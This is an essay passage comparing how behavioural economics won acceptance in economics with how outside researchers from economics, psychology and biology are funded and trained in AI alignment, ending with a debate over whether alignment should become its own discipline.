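Behavioural economics shows how outsiders can succeed in an established discipline that doesn't want them. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that people depart from economic theory in predictable ways. Eric Wanner, who had a doctorate in psychology, started a programme on the subject at the Sloan Foundation. He became president of the Russell Sage Foundation in 1986, according to AAPSS's *About Eric Wanner*. One early grant let the economist Richard Thaler spend a year with Kahneman. In Russell Sage Foundation's *Daniel Kahneman and Richard Thaler beginning behavioral economics*, Kahneman calls this the field's beginning.

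Many economists were hostile. In an interview published by the Russell Sage Foundation, Wanner recalled that finance economists at a 1986 conference in Chicago were "out to kill" the newcomers, and that some of the papers simply ridiculed them.

To publish in economics, the newcomers had to accept many of its standards. Economists expected a mathematical model, and they expected experimenters to pay people according to their choices. Kahneman and Tversky's idea that losses hurt more than gains please could meet the first demand. Suppose someone can toss a coin to win £110 or lose £100, and a loss counts *λ* times as much as a gain. The bet is worth

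*V* = ½ × 110 − ½ × *λ* × 100

With *λ* = 1, gains and losses count equally, so the bet is worth £5 and the person should accept. With *λ* = 2, it is worth −£45 and the person refuses. An economist could still model people as choosing the most valuable option, adding just one number and estimating it from data.

Behavioural economists also had to show that such effects mattered outside the laboratory, and studies of financial markets and household saving did much to persuade other economists. In gaining acceptance, they mostly gave up studying how people reach their decisions. The number *λ* describes a choice without explaining how the person made it. Work in an earlier form of behavioural economics, associated with Herbert Simon, had focused more on that process and stayed on the margins of the discipline.

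In *A Sense of Mission*, Heukelom (2012) argues that the foundations' behavioural economics programme mattered more for the sense of mission it gave Kahneman, Tversky, Thaler and their associates than for its resources, which he calls relatively modest. The Russell Sage Foundation also paid for a two-week summer institute and small grants for doctoral students when most universities didn't teach the subject. Kahneman and Thaler both won the Nobel Prize in economics, but many departments still give behavioural economics too small a place in their core courses and macroeconomists make little use of it, according to NOMIS Foundation's *Attentional and Perceptual Foundations of Economic Behavior*.

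### Old channels and new ones

| Programme | Whom it brought in | How long | What it paid for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macy conferences | Invited scientists from many fields | Ten meetings in seven years | The meetings |
| Russell Sage summer institute | Doctoral students and recent graduates | Two weeks | Training in behavioural economics |
| PIBBSS fellowship | Mostly researchers with or near a doctorate | About three months | A stipend, a mentor and usually housing |
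| Alignment Project | Researchers anywhere in the world | Usually 6–24 months | Salaries, computing and expert advice |
| Anthropic fellowship | People with or without a doctorate | Four months | A high salary and computing |

PIBBSS fellows spend a few months working on one problem with someone who can correct them, which guests at the Macy conferences never did. But most fellows need a job afterwards. The Sloan Foundation supported cognitive science in universities, where people could work together for years and often had a psychology department to fall back on. Grants from the Alignment Project are closer to the Sloan model, because a grant holder such as Bergemann keeps his chair in economics when the money ends.

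The Russell Sage institute taught psychologists' findings to young economists, who would later referee papers and hire colleagues in their own discipline. PIBBSS mainly does the reverse, teaching alignment to outsiders. A two-week course in experimental design or voting theory for doctoral students in machine learning would be closer to the Russell Sage model. The students would be better able to notice when a colleague misused a borrowed idea, without having to change careers.

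Company funding is another important difference. OpenAI provides £5.6 million of the Alignment Project's £27 million, about a fifth, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services also contribute. Each funder may score applications by its own criteria. A company would probably welcome a better reward model more than a study of whether competition makes companies release systems too early. There is no evidence that such preferences have influenced the awards. Companies can also offer access to models that a university couldn't build, but an outsider who depends on them for both money and models has good reason to choose a question they like.

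Slow research is risky because AI develops quickly. A psychologist may need a year to design an experiment, recruit people and get through review, and by then developers have often replaced the model. Carro and colleagues tested debates between copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and within the same year Vaid was running experiments on Opus 5.5. An experiment is more useful if others can repeat it cheaply on the next model. A finding about how people judge arguments may also stay relevant longer than a finding about one system.

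Alignment researchers have responded to this pace by posting results before review. A biologist can learn within days that a proposal ignores how training works. But most commenters on alignment forums know more about machine learning than biology, so they may miss a mistake in the biology, and readers may take a guess for an established result. Ralph Gerard had the same worry about the Macy group. The Chicago economists were slow, hostile critics, but they knew their subject and forced behavioural economists to produce better evidence.

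### Whether alignment should be its own discipline

Roytburg and Miller want safety and ethics research to become one "coherent discipline". They propose shared benchmarks, joint conference tracks that require technical and social scientists to write together, and review panels drawn from both groups. In *Towards Integrated Alignment*, Reis and La Cava (2025) also see a split among technical researchers, between those who study what models do and those who study what happens inside them. The two groups use different vocabularies and rarely talk to each other. The split exists partly because many companies keep their models' weights secret, so outsiders can study only behaviour. Reis and La Cava also call for a more unified field, but they want it to keep using very different methods of detecting faults, since similar methods may all miss the same fault.

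The history of cybernetics partly supports making alignment a discipline. Cyberneticians had no common skills to teach and few posts that outlasted their founders. A discipline of alignment could teach people enough machine learning, economics and psychology to check one another's work, and employ them after their grants ran out. It might also reward the forum posts and replications that an economics department ignores.

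But new departments can become as protective of their territory as old ones. Machine learning researchers would probably dominate an alignment department, as psychologists came to dominate cognitive science, and might soon expect every thesis to include an experiment on a language model. Economists and biologists who joined it would also leave behind some of the colleagues best able to correct them. Procaccia's theorems about voting are easier to trust because voting theorists with no stake in alignment can check them.

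A shared discipline wouldn't settle the disagreement between safety and ethics researchers either, because they disagree about priorities and evidence. Some ethics researchers think the attention to extinction risk takes money and talent away from people AI systems are already harming. Some safety researchers find the ethics researchers' recommendations too vague to build into a system.

A field can offer shared training without having its own departments. Behavioural economists had their own summer institute but could take jobs in economics departments, and alignment researchers could try the same arrangement at little cost. It would work only if ordinary departments were willing to hire and promote people who work on alignment. If economists and biologists complete their Alignment Project grants with good results but still can't find posts in their own disciplines, the case for alignment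 departments will be much stronger.
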